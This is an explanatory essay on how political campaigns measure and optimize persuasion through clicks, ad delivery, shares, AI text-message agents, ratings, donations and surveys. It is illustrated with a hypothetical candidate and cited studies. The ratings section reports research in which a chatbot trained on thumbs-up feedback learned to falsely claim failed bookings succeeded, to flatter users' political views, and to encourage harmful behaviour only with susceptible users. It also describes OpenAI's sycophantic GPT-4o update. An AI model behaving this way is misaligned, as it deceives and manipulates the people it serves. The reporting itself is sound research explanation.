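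*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses one model to make headlines more engaging and another to score them for clickbait. A campaign could use a similar filter to remove exaggerated ads, but it would still need another way to find out which of the remaining ads persuade people.

### When clicks are good enough

The best argument for clicks is that they record what people do, which neither people nor language models predict very well. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) showed a model with 8 billion parameters pairs of Upworthy headlines and asked which one it would click on. It chose the headline that readers had clicked on more often 53.7% of the time. After training on click data from earlier tests, the same model was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, was right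 72.1% of the time without this training.

One pair of headlines came from an article about mental illness in superheroes. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" got a click-through rate of 1.20%. A headline with the claim that Batman had PTSD and the question of why no one called him crazy got 0.27%. Both untrained models favored the Batman headline. The smaller one generally favored headlines with questions, although questions reduced clicks.

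The 86.5% can't be compared with the 57% for AdLlama's reward model, because Jung and An used only pairs with a statistically clear winner. It does show that clicks follow a pattern that a model can learn from text. An operator who wants clicks should train on click data rather than on people's opinions about what will get clicks.

Comparing texts within one ad also removes some of the errors in clicks. If a third of all clicks on a phone ad are stray taps, but they are spread evenly over two versions of the text, they don't change which version gets more clicks. The same goes for the effects of the image, the time of day and the advertiser's popularity. The comparison doesn't correct for curiosity, because that depends on the wording. A text that hides the point of the story ("You won't believe what he voted for") gets more clicks from curious people than one that states it.

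Clicks are therefore most useful when the operator wants people to do something that requires a click. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports an experiment with ads on X that tried to get people who followed misinformation to follow other accounts. The researchers used clicks because changes at X kept them from counting new followers for every ad. The ads got 296 clicks from 28,582 views, or 1.04%. Nobody could follow an account through the ad without clicking first, so at most about 1% of views could have led to a follow. The researchers could therefore conclude that the ads had failed without measuring follows directly.

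Some campaign tasks require a click, such as getting people to register to vote through an online form. If Marsh runs ads for this, she should still check how many people complete the form. If one ad brings 300 clicks and 30 completed forms, and another brings 240 clicks and 36 forms, the second is better for her purpose. If completion rates are about the same for most of her ads, she can go back to comparing clicks, which will give her an answer sooner.

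By contrast, even if only 1% of viewers click on her ad about the maternity ward, it could persuade many more, because a voter can read the ad, decide to support her and scroll on.

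## Choosing whom to reach: likely responders and persuadable people

The effect of an ad also depends on who sees it, which an online advertiser only partly controls. On Facebook, Marsh would upload the ad, describe an audience, set a budget and choose an objective. Two common objectives are "Reach", which shows the ad to as many people as possible, and "Traffic", which shows it to the people most likely to click. Facebook's ad auction considers the predicted chance of a response as well as the bid, so an ad that Facebook expects to do well can beat one with a higher bid. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) quotes Facebook telling advertisers that relevant ads "often cost less and see more results".

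This process finds people who are likely to respond, but some of them would have responded without the ad. Suppose Marsh asks Facebook for visits to her website, and Facebook counts any visit in the week after a person sees the ad. The ad raises the share of her supporters who visit that week from 10% to 10.5%, and the share of undecided voters who do from 1% to 2%. Showing it once to 10,000 people costs about $250.

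| Per 10,000 people who see the ad | Supporters | Undecided voters |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that Facebook counts | 1,050 | 200 |
| Visits that the ad caused | 50 | 100 |
| Cost per counted visit | $0.24 | $1.25 |
| Cost per visit that the ad caused | $5.00 | $2.50 |

If Marsh will pay $1 per visit, a supporter is worth 10.5 cents to her in the auction and an undecided voter 2 cents. Her ad will win far more auctions for supporters, and her dashboard will show that their visits cost about a fifth as much. But the ad does twice as much among undecided voters. Marketers call the relevant quantity uplift:

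uplift = P(response with the ad) − P(response without the ad)

Uplift is the treatment effect for a particular kind of person, here 0.5 points for supporters and 1 point for undecided voters. A system that learns only from people who saw the ad can estimate how they respond after seeing it, but not how they would have responded without it, however much data it collects.

Choosing likely responders works well when they are also the people the ad influences most. That is plausible for a shop, since someone who often buys running shoes may be the easiest person to sell another pair to. It is less plausible for persuasion, because a committed supporter already plans to vote for Marsh. Ads aimed at supporters can still raise turnout, since some supporters would otherwise stay home. Acronym's ads seem to have raised turnout slightly among people who leaned towards Biden.

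Subscription businesses have the same problem when they try to retain customers. They usually send offers to the customers they predict are most likely to leave. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) argued that the customers at highest risk are not necessarily the best targets. Some of them may have decided to leave whatever the company offers. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*, choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer instead would cut departures by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points.

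Uplift can also be negative. In a field experiment reported in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, a company encouraged some customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of those customers left, compared with 6% of the control group. The message may have prompted people to think about a subscription they would otherwise have kept out of habit. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* reports two field experiments in which campaigns were significantly more profitable when customers were ranked by how the offer would affect both their behavior and later profits than when competing methods were used.

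### How Facebook delivered political ads

Ali and colleagues spent about $13,700 on political ads in 2019 to find out whom Facebook would show them to. Facebook reported viewers' region but not their politics, so the researchers inferred party from region. They uploaded lists of registered Democrats from one half of North Carolina's media markets and Republicans from the other half, then repeated the test with the halves reversed. They ran an ad for Bernie Sanders, an ad for Donald Trump and a neutral ad about voting, all with the same audiences, budgets and "Traffic" objective. Democrats made up about 69% of the people who saw the Sanders ad, 39% of those who saw the Trump ad and 47% of those who saw the neutral one.

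The skew also appeared when the researchers chose reach instead of clicks as the ads' goal. On the first day of one of these tests, the Sanders ad reached 4,772 conservatives at $15.39 per thousand views, while the Trump ad reached 7,588 at $10.98. In a week-long test, reaching a thousand liberals cost $21 with the Sanders ad and more than $40 with the Trump ad.

People's reactions to the ads could have caused these results, so the researchers also ran three ads that looked identical to users and led them to the same voter registration page. When Facebook's software checked where the ads led, it was sent to Trump's website for one, Sanders's for another and a neutral site for the third. Delivery was still skewed, and reaching the less sympathetic audience cost up to 1.5 times as much. Facebook must have based part of its prediction on the linked page, before anyone had reacted.

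The researchers ran their own ads on small budgets, and the skew did not appear in every test. When they uploaded lists of political donors instead of registered voters, they found no significant difference, perhaps because Facebook had too little information about those people. They also didn't measure whether the ads persuaded anyone, so the evidence shows that Facebook favored sympathetic viewers, but not that another audience would have been better for the campaigns.

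The price difference can change which audience is better. If undecided voters cost Marsh twice as much to reach as supporters, the cost of each visit the ad causes among them rises from $2.50 to $5, the same as among supporters. To choose well, she needs both the price and the uplift, but her dashboard shows only the price.

### What political advertisers could ask for in 2025 and 2026

A platform can optimize ad delivery for an outcome only if it can observe that outcome. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, list web page visits, app installations and online purchases as common outcomes in Meta's tests. The nearest equivalents for a US campaign are page visits, sign-ups and donations. A campaign can also have the platform optimize for clicks, or for reach, which doesn't depend on a response.

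Some platforms also limit how a campaign can describe its audience. Google, for example, restricted audience targeting for US election ads to age, gender and location down to the postal code. Ali and colleagues pointed out that such limits can increase the delivery system's influence, because a broad audience gives the platform more people to choose from.

Google and Meta, the two largest sellers of online ads in the EU, stopped carrying political ads there before new EU rules took full effect in October 2025. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, and both cited legal uncertainty. The rules require, among other things, that people give separate consent before anyone uses their personal data to target political ads at them. Parties could still post on Facebook and Instagram without paying, so they kept likes, shares and comments as signals but lost the responses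 to paid ads on those platforms.

### Tests in which the two groups differ

In Marsh's Monday experiment, everyone in each group saw the ad. A platform's own A/B tool, by contrast, only randomizes which ad each user is eligible to see. The delivery system then selects which eligible users see it, separately for each ad. Researchers call the result divergent delivery.

Suppose Marsh repeats the test of A, the maternity ward ad, and C, the attack ad, with such a tool, and the click-through rates are again 2.1% and 3.4%. They could have come about like this:

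| Ad | Rate among people who follow politics | Rate among everyone else | Share of viewers who follow politics | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, maternity ward | 5.7% | 1.2% | 20% | 2.1% |
| C, attack | 5.0% | 1.0% | 60% | 3.4% |

A has a higher click rate than C in both groups, but C wins overall by a wide margin because the platform showed it mostly to people who click a lot. Marsh sees only the overall result in the last column.

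Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, ran into this problem while helping the city of Detroit recruit staff. They tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram, which reached 96,150 people in three weeks. Women made up 52.2% of viewers for the ads about domestic violence officers and 47.4% for the ads about patrol officers. That difference is small, but gender is one of the few characteristics that Facebook reports, and an advertiser can't correct for the many unreported ones that affect delivery.

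Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests using demographic data, activity data, and the 72 numbers that represent each user in Meta's ad-ranking system. Of the differences between audiences, 22% were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

They also found that careful settings can reduce the problem. When both ads had identical objectives, targeting, budgets, bids and placements, the audiences showed no imbalance. But only three of the 181,890 tests met all these conditions, and a search over two years found 17 more. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on how comments under a post affect readers, followed this advice and also optimized for reach instead of engagement. The experiments by Ali and colleagues suggest that a reach objective alone is not enough.

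None of this matters much if Marsh only wants to know which ad will get more clicks on the same platform with the same settings. In the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), Braun and Schwartz advise advertisers to keep using the tools for that purpose. It becomes a problem if she concludes that voters care more about the incumbent's attendance than about the maternity ward, and rewrites her mail and speeches to match.

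A well-known experiment on targeted persuasion was also disputed over divergent delivery. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues used people's Facebook Likes to guess their personalities. In one test, they showed 3.1 million women a beauty retailer's ads, some written for extraverts and others for introverts. Ads that matched the audience led to 238 purchases, compared with 152 for mismatched ads shown to about the same number of women. The click-through rate was 0.33% in both cases, so a system that learned from clicks would have detected no difference between them.

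Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's delivery system might have shown the different ads to different people within each audience. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results.

Their second test, for a crossword app, gives the objection some support. Matching the ad to the audience significantly raised the installation rate only among people whose Likes suggested low openness to new experiences, from 0.41% to 0.96%. In that group, the matching ad reached 18,210 people and the other ad reached 8,926. In the high-openness group, where matching made no significant difference, the two ads reached similar numbers of people. Delivery was uneven where the effect was largest, but that doesn't prove that the ads reached different kinds of people.

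### Holdout groups and the alternatives

On an ad platform, the control group is a holdout group of randomly chosen people from whom the platform withholds the ad. In Facebook's Conversion Lift test, Marsh's ad enters the auctions for both groups. If it wins the auction for someone in the holdout group, Facebook shows that person the runner-up, the ad they would have seen if Marsh had not advertised. The test compares everyone in the two groups who could have seen the ad, whether or not they did. Comparing only the viewers with everyone else would mix the ad's effect with the delivery system's choices about who sees it.

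Burtch and colleagues checked 3,204 of these tests and found that only 0.16% of the differences between groups exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. But a holdout does not make two ads comparable. If Marsh runs A and C with a holdout group for each, she learns each ad's effect on the people Facebook chose for it. The difference between the two effects may still come from the audiences.

Many advertisers skip the holdout and try to correct statistically for the differences between viewers and non-viewers. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested how well this works on 663 Facebook experiments with known effects. They used more than 5,000 characteristics for each user, including Facebook's own predictions of how the user would respond. For purchases, registrations and similar outcomes, the true median increase was 5%. The better of their two methods estimated it at 24%,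 and the other at 64%. For page views and other early steps, the true median was 29%, and the estimates were 83% and 173%.

The researchers blame the data more than the methods. Facebook runs a new auction each time it can show someone an ad, and it doesn't keep all the data that went into each auction. A campaign knows far less about Facebook's users than Facebook does, so it should expect to do no better.

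The same researchers had more success using past experiments to predict the effects of campaigns that had no holdout. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023, revised 2026) trained a model on 2,226 measured effects from Meta experiments. The model predicted how many additional responses, such as page views or purchases, a campaign produced per dollar. On experiments it had not seen, it explained 88% of the variation, compared with 19% for the industry's usual measure, which counts every response within seven days of a click on the ad.

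But the model relied heavily on that same measure. A simpler version explained 46% of the variation without it and 85% with it. Unadjusted, the click-based count overstated the true effect by a third on average, and was double the true effect for travel companies. It became a good predictor once experiments had shown how much to discount it in each kind of ad campaign. However, it counted clicks followed by purchases, which are much more informative than clicks alone, and a political campaign has no record of votes to use instead.

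The method also needs many experiments. With 50 measured effects to learn from, it explained 37% of the variation, and with 400 it explained 72%. Each experiment showed ads to a test group of at least a million people. A model trained on 2019 data explained 60% of the variation in 2020 effects, compared with 81% for one trained on 2020 campaigns, so tests from the last election may be a weaker guide to the next one. Amazon already uses a version of the method, and Meta has developed a similar one, but no House campaign could collect that much data. The method also predicts the effect of a whole campaign, so Marsh can't use it to choose which voters to reach.

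### What it costs to optimize for uplift

To choose people by uplift, a campaign needs a randomized test that records each person's characteristics along with the outcome. It can then train one model to predict responses among people assigned to the ad and another to predict responses in the holdout group, and subtract the second prediction from the first. Estimating uplift takes far more data than predicting responses because both predictions contain errors and they usually differ only slightly from each other.

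In Marsh's example, about 125 supporters and 125 undecided voters who have seen the ad are enough to show that supporters respond more, at the same 80% power and 5% significance level. To show that undecided voters have the higher uplift, she needs about 67,000 people in each of four groups (supporters and undecided voters, with and without the ad), or 268,000 in all. That sample is enough for one comparison, on website visits. Detecting the same half-point difference in uplift on vote choice in a close race, for example between younger and older undecided voters, would take about 314,000 people in each of four groups.

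A campaign that uses a holdout also gives up the chance to persuade the people in it. Advertisers usually keep the holdout small. The median was 10% of the audience in the experiments that Gordon and colleagues analyzed. A 90/10 split needs about 2.8 times as many people as an even split to be equally precise.

Marsh can avoid part of this problem by using a voter file to leave out people who almost certainly support her, then uploading the remaining names to Meta as the audience for her persuasion ads. Facebook will still favor the people on that list who are most likely to respond, although optimizing for reach should weaken this effect. Her dashboard will also look worse, because the people she left out visit her website most.

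## Replies, shares, ratings and donations

Sharing a post, answering a text message, rating a chatbot or giving money shows that somebody cared about a message. These acts look like better evidence that the message worked than ad clicks do, because they usually take more effort. But they may come from committed supporters or angry opponents, and a campaign has little chance of changing how either group votes.

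### Shares and reactions

A share records that someone passed a post on. The post may have changed that person's mind, but people also share things to show which side they are on, to make fun of an opponent or to start an argument. Unlike a click, a share has some value of its own, because it spreads the message for free. However, the message may spread mostly among people who already agree with it, since people follow and retweet members of their own political group far more than they do people outside it.

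In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden analyzed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by US news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to the other side, such as the names of its politicians or labels like "left-wing". Each of these words was associated with about 67% higher odds of a share or retweet, after adjustment for factors such as the account's number of followers. Emotional language mattered less. In the news outlets' posts, each moral-emotional word was associated with 10% to 17% more shares. Words about the poster's own side had mixed effects, and in tweets by members of Congress they were associated with 15% to 25% fewer retweets.

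Facebook's reaction buttons roughly indicate why people respond. In posts by liberal news outlets, each word about the other side was associated with more than three times as many "angry" reactions and almost three times as many "haha" reactions. The pattern was similar but weaker for conservative outlets. Words about the outlet's own side were associated with more "love" reactions.

But a post can name an opponent without attacking one. One of the most widely shared posts announced that the House had impeached Trump, and for a liberal outlet, "Trump" counted as a word about the other side. People would have shared that news however an outlet worded it. So some of the 67% probably reflects the news itself rather than the wording, and Ellen Marsh shouldn't expect that much from adding the incumbent's name to a post. A model trained on old posts and their share counts would still learn from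 the same correlation, so it would probably add the name anyway.

The predictors of engagement also change with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* covers posts by partisan accounts around the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump on July 13, 2024, and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race eight days later. Hostility towards the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement for both parties, but solidarity with one's own side became much more predictive immediately after those events. A model trained on data from June would have given solidarity too little weight in late July.

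Platforms use the same signals to decide which posts people see. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared that ranking with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 US users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated the tweets from both sets in mixed order.

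Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement and stated satisfaction agreed, but only slightly. They conflicted for political tweets, where users rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than tweets in the chronological feed. The political tweets it chose also expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers feel worse about the other party.

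A campaign that optimized for what users say they want could end up showing voters what they already believe. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' ratings, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mainly by dropping tweets from the other party and attacks on the user's own party. Attacks on the other party stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a larger pool might give a different result.

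Neither kind of ranking measures persuasion. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt right after each tweet. They also cite an experiment in which a different ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on hostility between the parties over periods of up to three months.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favor posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. The Wall Street Journal used internal documents to describe the scoring system in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like was worth one point, a reaction such as "love" or "angry" five, and a substantial comment thirty. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how closely the people were connected.

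Suppose Marsh's post about the maternity ward gets 400 likes and nothing else, so it scores 400 points before any adjustment. Her attack on the incumbent gets 100 likes, 40 angry reactions and 20 long comments, half of which call her a liar, and it scores 900. Facebook had meant to reward conversation between people who know each other, but the scoring also rewards quarrels because they produce long comments too.

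According to the Journal, Facebook researchers wrote in an internal report in April 2019 that political parties in Europe had complained that the change pushed them towards negative posts. Staff of one party in Poland estimated that they had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and they blamed the algorithm. Parties in Spain had also learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some parties worried about the long-term effect on democracy but kept posting what got engagement.

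These are the parties' own accounts, and the parties had reason to blame Facebook. The Polish estimate also describes what a party posted, not how people voted. But it does show people running the feedback loop by hand. They watched the engagement figures, changed their messages, and within about a year were running a kind of campaign they said they disliked.

Facebook later changed the weights several times, according to the Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (2021). Facebook cut the angry reaction to four points in 2018 and all reactions to one and a half in the spring of 2020. That September, it cut the angry reaction to zero. Its researchers had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. After the last cut, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and they were as active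 on Facebook as before.

In 2021, Facebook also began giving predicted comments and shares less weight when ranking political posts. In January 2025, Meta said it would go back to treating political posts more like other posts. What a party learned in 2019 about which posts spread therefore reflected both voters' reactions and ranking weights that Facebook later replaced.

### Replies and long conversations

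A reply to a campaign's text message shows only that someone wrote back. In Campaigns & Elections' *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, Thomas Carroll, who runs the texting company Convos, describes replies in which voters ask where to vote, dispute a policy, or opt out in words the software doesn't recognize. He warns that high delivery and open rates can look like success without showing whether the campaign identified a single supporter. A high reply rate has much the same weakness if nobody reads the replies.

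Convos is one of several companies whose AI agents texted voters before the 2026 midterms. Its agent answers voters' questions using the candidate's biography, policies and events, which the campaign supplies (Campaigns & Elections, *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*). The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told Javaid (2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*) that a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over once the voter answers. The reply rate therefore mostly measures how voters respond to a message that the AI didn't write, while the AI has more influence on how long the conversation lasts.

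The systems record what people say as well as how often they reply. Convos shows campaigns which questions and frustrations come up most, according to Deseret News (2026). IONCandidate, an Akillion system that its partner Subtext announced in June 2026, adds every exchange to the person's voter file, and campaigns use the conversations to decide whom to contact next. Akillion's chief executive said that it collects "real polling data automatically", but the data come from the few people who chose to answer a campaign's text, whereas pollsters try to reach a representative sample.

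Some candidates mainly want to listen. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "pretty against AI" but used it to make people feel heard (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). A reply is much closer to that goal than to the goal of winning votes.

The companies and their clients have published these figures:

| System and use | Texts | What they counted |
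|---|---|---|
| Convos, Wisconsin Supreme Court race, spring 2026 | Over 1.1 million people | More than 10,000 people replied |
| Vector Political, first half of 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, some lasting hours |
| Akillion, one campaign focused on Washington, D.C. | Nearly 71,000 texts | 2% replied, fewer than 1% opted out, 115 donations |

The Convos figures come from Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the Vector Political figures from Javaid, and the Akillion figures from Subtext.

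These numbers are hard to compare, or even to interpret individually. Vector Political also says that 5% to 10% of people respond, which would mean at least 125,000 replies if each text went to a different person. Perhaps it counts only long exchanges as conversations, since it says that 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. Subtext says that nearly 14% of the people who engaged with the Akillion campaign became donors. But 2% of 71,000 is 1,420 people, and 14% of them would be about 199 donors, more than the number of donations.

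None of the three describes an effect on attitudes or votes. In Wisconsin, Convos worked for Defend Our Courts, a group that supported Chris Taylor and sent the texts to voters it had identified as undecided. Taylor won by a wide margin, but one election result can't show what the texts contributed.

Experiments suggest that conversations with chatbots can change opinions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) randomly assigned Americans recruited online to a chatbot, a short advocacy video or something unrelated. The chatbots raised support for making immigrants in the country illegally eligible for in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for the video. The researchers measured support right after the conversation, among people who had signed up for a survey.

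If Convos had moved its 10,000 repliers that much, it would have gained about 2,000 supporters among the 1.1 million people it texted. That assumption is generous, because people find it easier to ignore a campaign's text than a survey they have signed up for. The effect on those who never replied could matter as much. *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) reports an experiment on roughly 7.1 million people in which ordinary texts, with no AI, raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 points. The same effect on 1.1 million people would add 2,750 voters. Some of them would vote for the other candidate, and a system that learns from replies would miss nearly all of the 2,750.

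Defend Our Courts had a long enough list to test whether its texts changed turnout. If it had texted a random half and compared the two halves' turnout in the voter file, it could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.27 percentage points, close to the effect of ordinary texts. To find out whether the conversations changed anyone's preference, it would also have had to survey both halves.

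Vendors often point to long conversations as a good sign. Andrew Missey, a co-founder of Convos, told Campaigns & Elections that some people have "longer, more meaningful conversations" when they know they are texting with an AI, though he called this anecdotal. But some people keep texting a campaign's chatbot because they are bored or lonely, or because they want to make it say something embarrassing in the candidate's name.

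The best evidence on message length comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026). In one of its experiments, people in the UK discussed a policy by text with one of three persuaders: an AI, the same kind of AI limited to human typing speed and about 50 words per message, or an elite debater the researchers had coached.

| Persuader | Average length (turns) | Persuasive effect compared with the restricted AI |
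|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 6.5 | 4.2 points higher |
| Restricted AI | 6.4 | (baseline) |
| Coached debaters | 4.7 | About the same |

An optimizer that counted turns would have wrongly rated the two versions of the AI as equal and the debaters as clearly worse. The unrestricted AI differed by putting far more information into each message, which the number of turns doesn't measure. Conversation length could still help spot failures, since a chatbot that loses most voters after one message can't tell them much.

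### Ratings

A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer when they read it. The answer may have been correct and useful, or flattering, or false in a way the user couldn't see. Chatbot companies get many of these ratings for free, which makes the ratings attractive as training data.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from user ratings. They started with a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all the test scenarios. Other models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards answers that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then used the new version in the next round.

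In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the chatbot reported it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. A real traveler would give a good rating and only find out later, at the airport, that there was no booking.

In another scenario, users asked about politics in a way that revealed their own views, and the model learned to agree strongly, however extreme those views were. This is a bad result for a persuasion optimizer, even one with an unscrupulous operator. A chatbot for Marsh that learned from ratings would tell both her supporters and the incumbent's supporters that they were right, which would raise its ratings without changing anyone's vote.

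Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users susceptible. In conversations about personal problems, these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior, such as drug use, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged harmful behavior only with them. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about two with susceptible users, and there would be a 13% chance that it included none. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often showed little change.

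The simulation made this targeting easier than it would be with real voters. The background text for susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the text for the others described them as independent. Real voters don't come with such descriptions, but a campaign's texting system that stores every earlier exchange in the voter file may have information that is almost as useful.

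Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behavior only a little, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

A real case followed within six months. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

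Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead based on the automated tests and the A/B test. The A/B test couldn't give much warning because it measured roughly the same thing as the ratings used in training, which was whether people liked the model's answers. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

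### Donations

It is hard to donate money by accident, though it can happen. Donors may already support the candidate, and they may also be giving because of a deadline, fear of the other side or a promise that someone will match the gift.

For *Manipulative Tactics Are the Norm in Political Emails* (2023), Mathur, Wang and colleagues collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and political organizations during the 2020 election cycle. They looked for six tactics that get people to open an email. Three deceive the reader outright, for example by making the message look like part of an ongoing conversation, and the median sender used them in 5% of emails. The other three, such as sensational subject lines, rely on curiosity or pressure, and the median sender used them in 37%.

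The researchers received emails at addresses in different parts of the country, and differences between the emails showed that senders were testing variants. Opened emails or donations serve as the feedback signal in these tests. A test that measures opens will favor a fake reply over an honest subject line whenever more people open it, and that day's results won't include the annoyance it causes.

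One such tactic was a pre-ticked box on the Trump campaign's donation pages that made a gift recurring. Goldmacher (2021) described it in the New York Times' *How Trump Steered Supporters Into Unwitting Donations*. The gift repeated monthly at first, and weekly by September 2020. Donors who didn't want this had to notice the box and untick it. Otherwise, the repeat charges eventually appeared on their bank statements. A supporter who gave $25 seven weeks before the election and missed the box would have given $200 by election day.

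Many donors wanted their money back. In the last two and a half months of 2020, the Trump campaign and the Republican Party issued more than 530,000 online refunds, worth $64.3 million. Biden's campaign and the Democratic Party issued 37,000, worth $5.6 million. Over the whole year, Trump's operation refunded 10.7% of what it raised through its online donation platform, compared with 2.2% for Biden's.

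*Dark Defaults* (Posner, Simonov and colleagues, 2023) estimated that weekly boxes raised donations by more than $43 million and refunds by almost $3 million. The estimate relies on campaigns having introduced the boxes at different times. (The Times' refund total is much larger because it includes refunds for every reason, such as gifts over the legal limit.) The boxes increased only weekly donations, which suggests that many donors hadn't meant to give every week, but campaigns kept most of the money. Even the money they later returned had been available when it mattered most, much like an interest-free loan. If the target outcome was cash before election day, donations were a good signal of it, though at the donors' expense.

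The later loss can be larger than the gain when it falls on future donations. Suppose Marsh has 100,000 email subscribers and sends each half of the list a different appeal:

| | Plain appeal | False deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raised that day | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| People who unsubscribe | 50 | 1,050 |
| Expected loss from unsubscribers over the next 20 emails | $200 | $4,200 |
| Total after the loss | $9,800 | $8,800 |

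The false deadline raises $3,000 more on the day but $1,000 less by the end of the campaign. This assumes that each person who unsubscribed would have given the average of 20 cents per email. People who unsubscribe probably care less than the rest, and if they would have given less than three-quarters of the average, the false deadline raises more overall. Marsh can't settle this from the day's donations. She would have to keep the two halves of her list separate, send both the same emails from then on, and compare their total donations by election day, minus refunds.

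The Akillion campaign's figures have the same gap. The campaign reported 115 donations and an opt-out rate below 1%, which could mean that as many as 700 people asked not to be contacted again.

Donations are a much better signal when the operator wants donations and compares persuaders fairly. In another of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI and professional fundraisers from a UK firm ask people by text to give real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective. Because the experiment measured donations directly, Marsh could reasonably hope to raise more money by using the AI's method in her own fundraising.

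## Surveys taken soon after people see a message

Campaigns can also measure persuasion more directly, by showing an ad to some of the people in a survey and asking everyone in it how they plan to vote. Hewitt and colleagues analyzed 146 Swayable tests of this kind, all for Democratic or other left-leaning campaigns.

In a typical 2020 test, Swayable recruited people online and first asked them about themselves, including their party and their opinion of Donald Trump. Software then randomly showed each person either one of the campaign's videos or a public service announcement on a topic like smoking or texting while driving. Right afterwards, everyone rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate, from 0 to 10. The ad's estimated effect is the difference between the average rating from people who saw it and the average from people who saw the announcement. Testing costs about $2.50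 per person.

Unlike clicks, the answers concern the vote and come from everyone who saw the ad, and no delivery algorithm chooses the audience.

The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100, so an effect of 2 points doesn't necessarily mean that two people in a hundred changed their vote. It could also mean that one person in five moved up a single step, say from 8 to 9, and would have voted for the candidate either way. Hewitt and colleagues checked for this by counting only which side of the midpoint people were on, and got similar results.

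### How much ads differ

| Races | People per ad | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 479 | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below the presidency | 348 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, president | 717 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

Nobody can observe an ad's true effect, so the researchers had to work out the last column indirectly. Even if all ads worked equally well, their estimated effects would differ by chance. The sample sizes show how much chance variation to expect, and the rest reflects real differences between ads:

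variance of the estimates ≈ variance of the true effects + variance due to chance

If the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.3 points and chance alone would produce 1.2, the true effects would have a standard deviation of √(1.3² − 1.2²), or 0.5 points.

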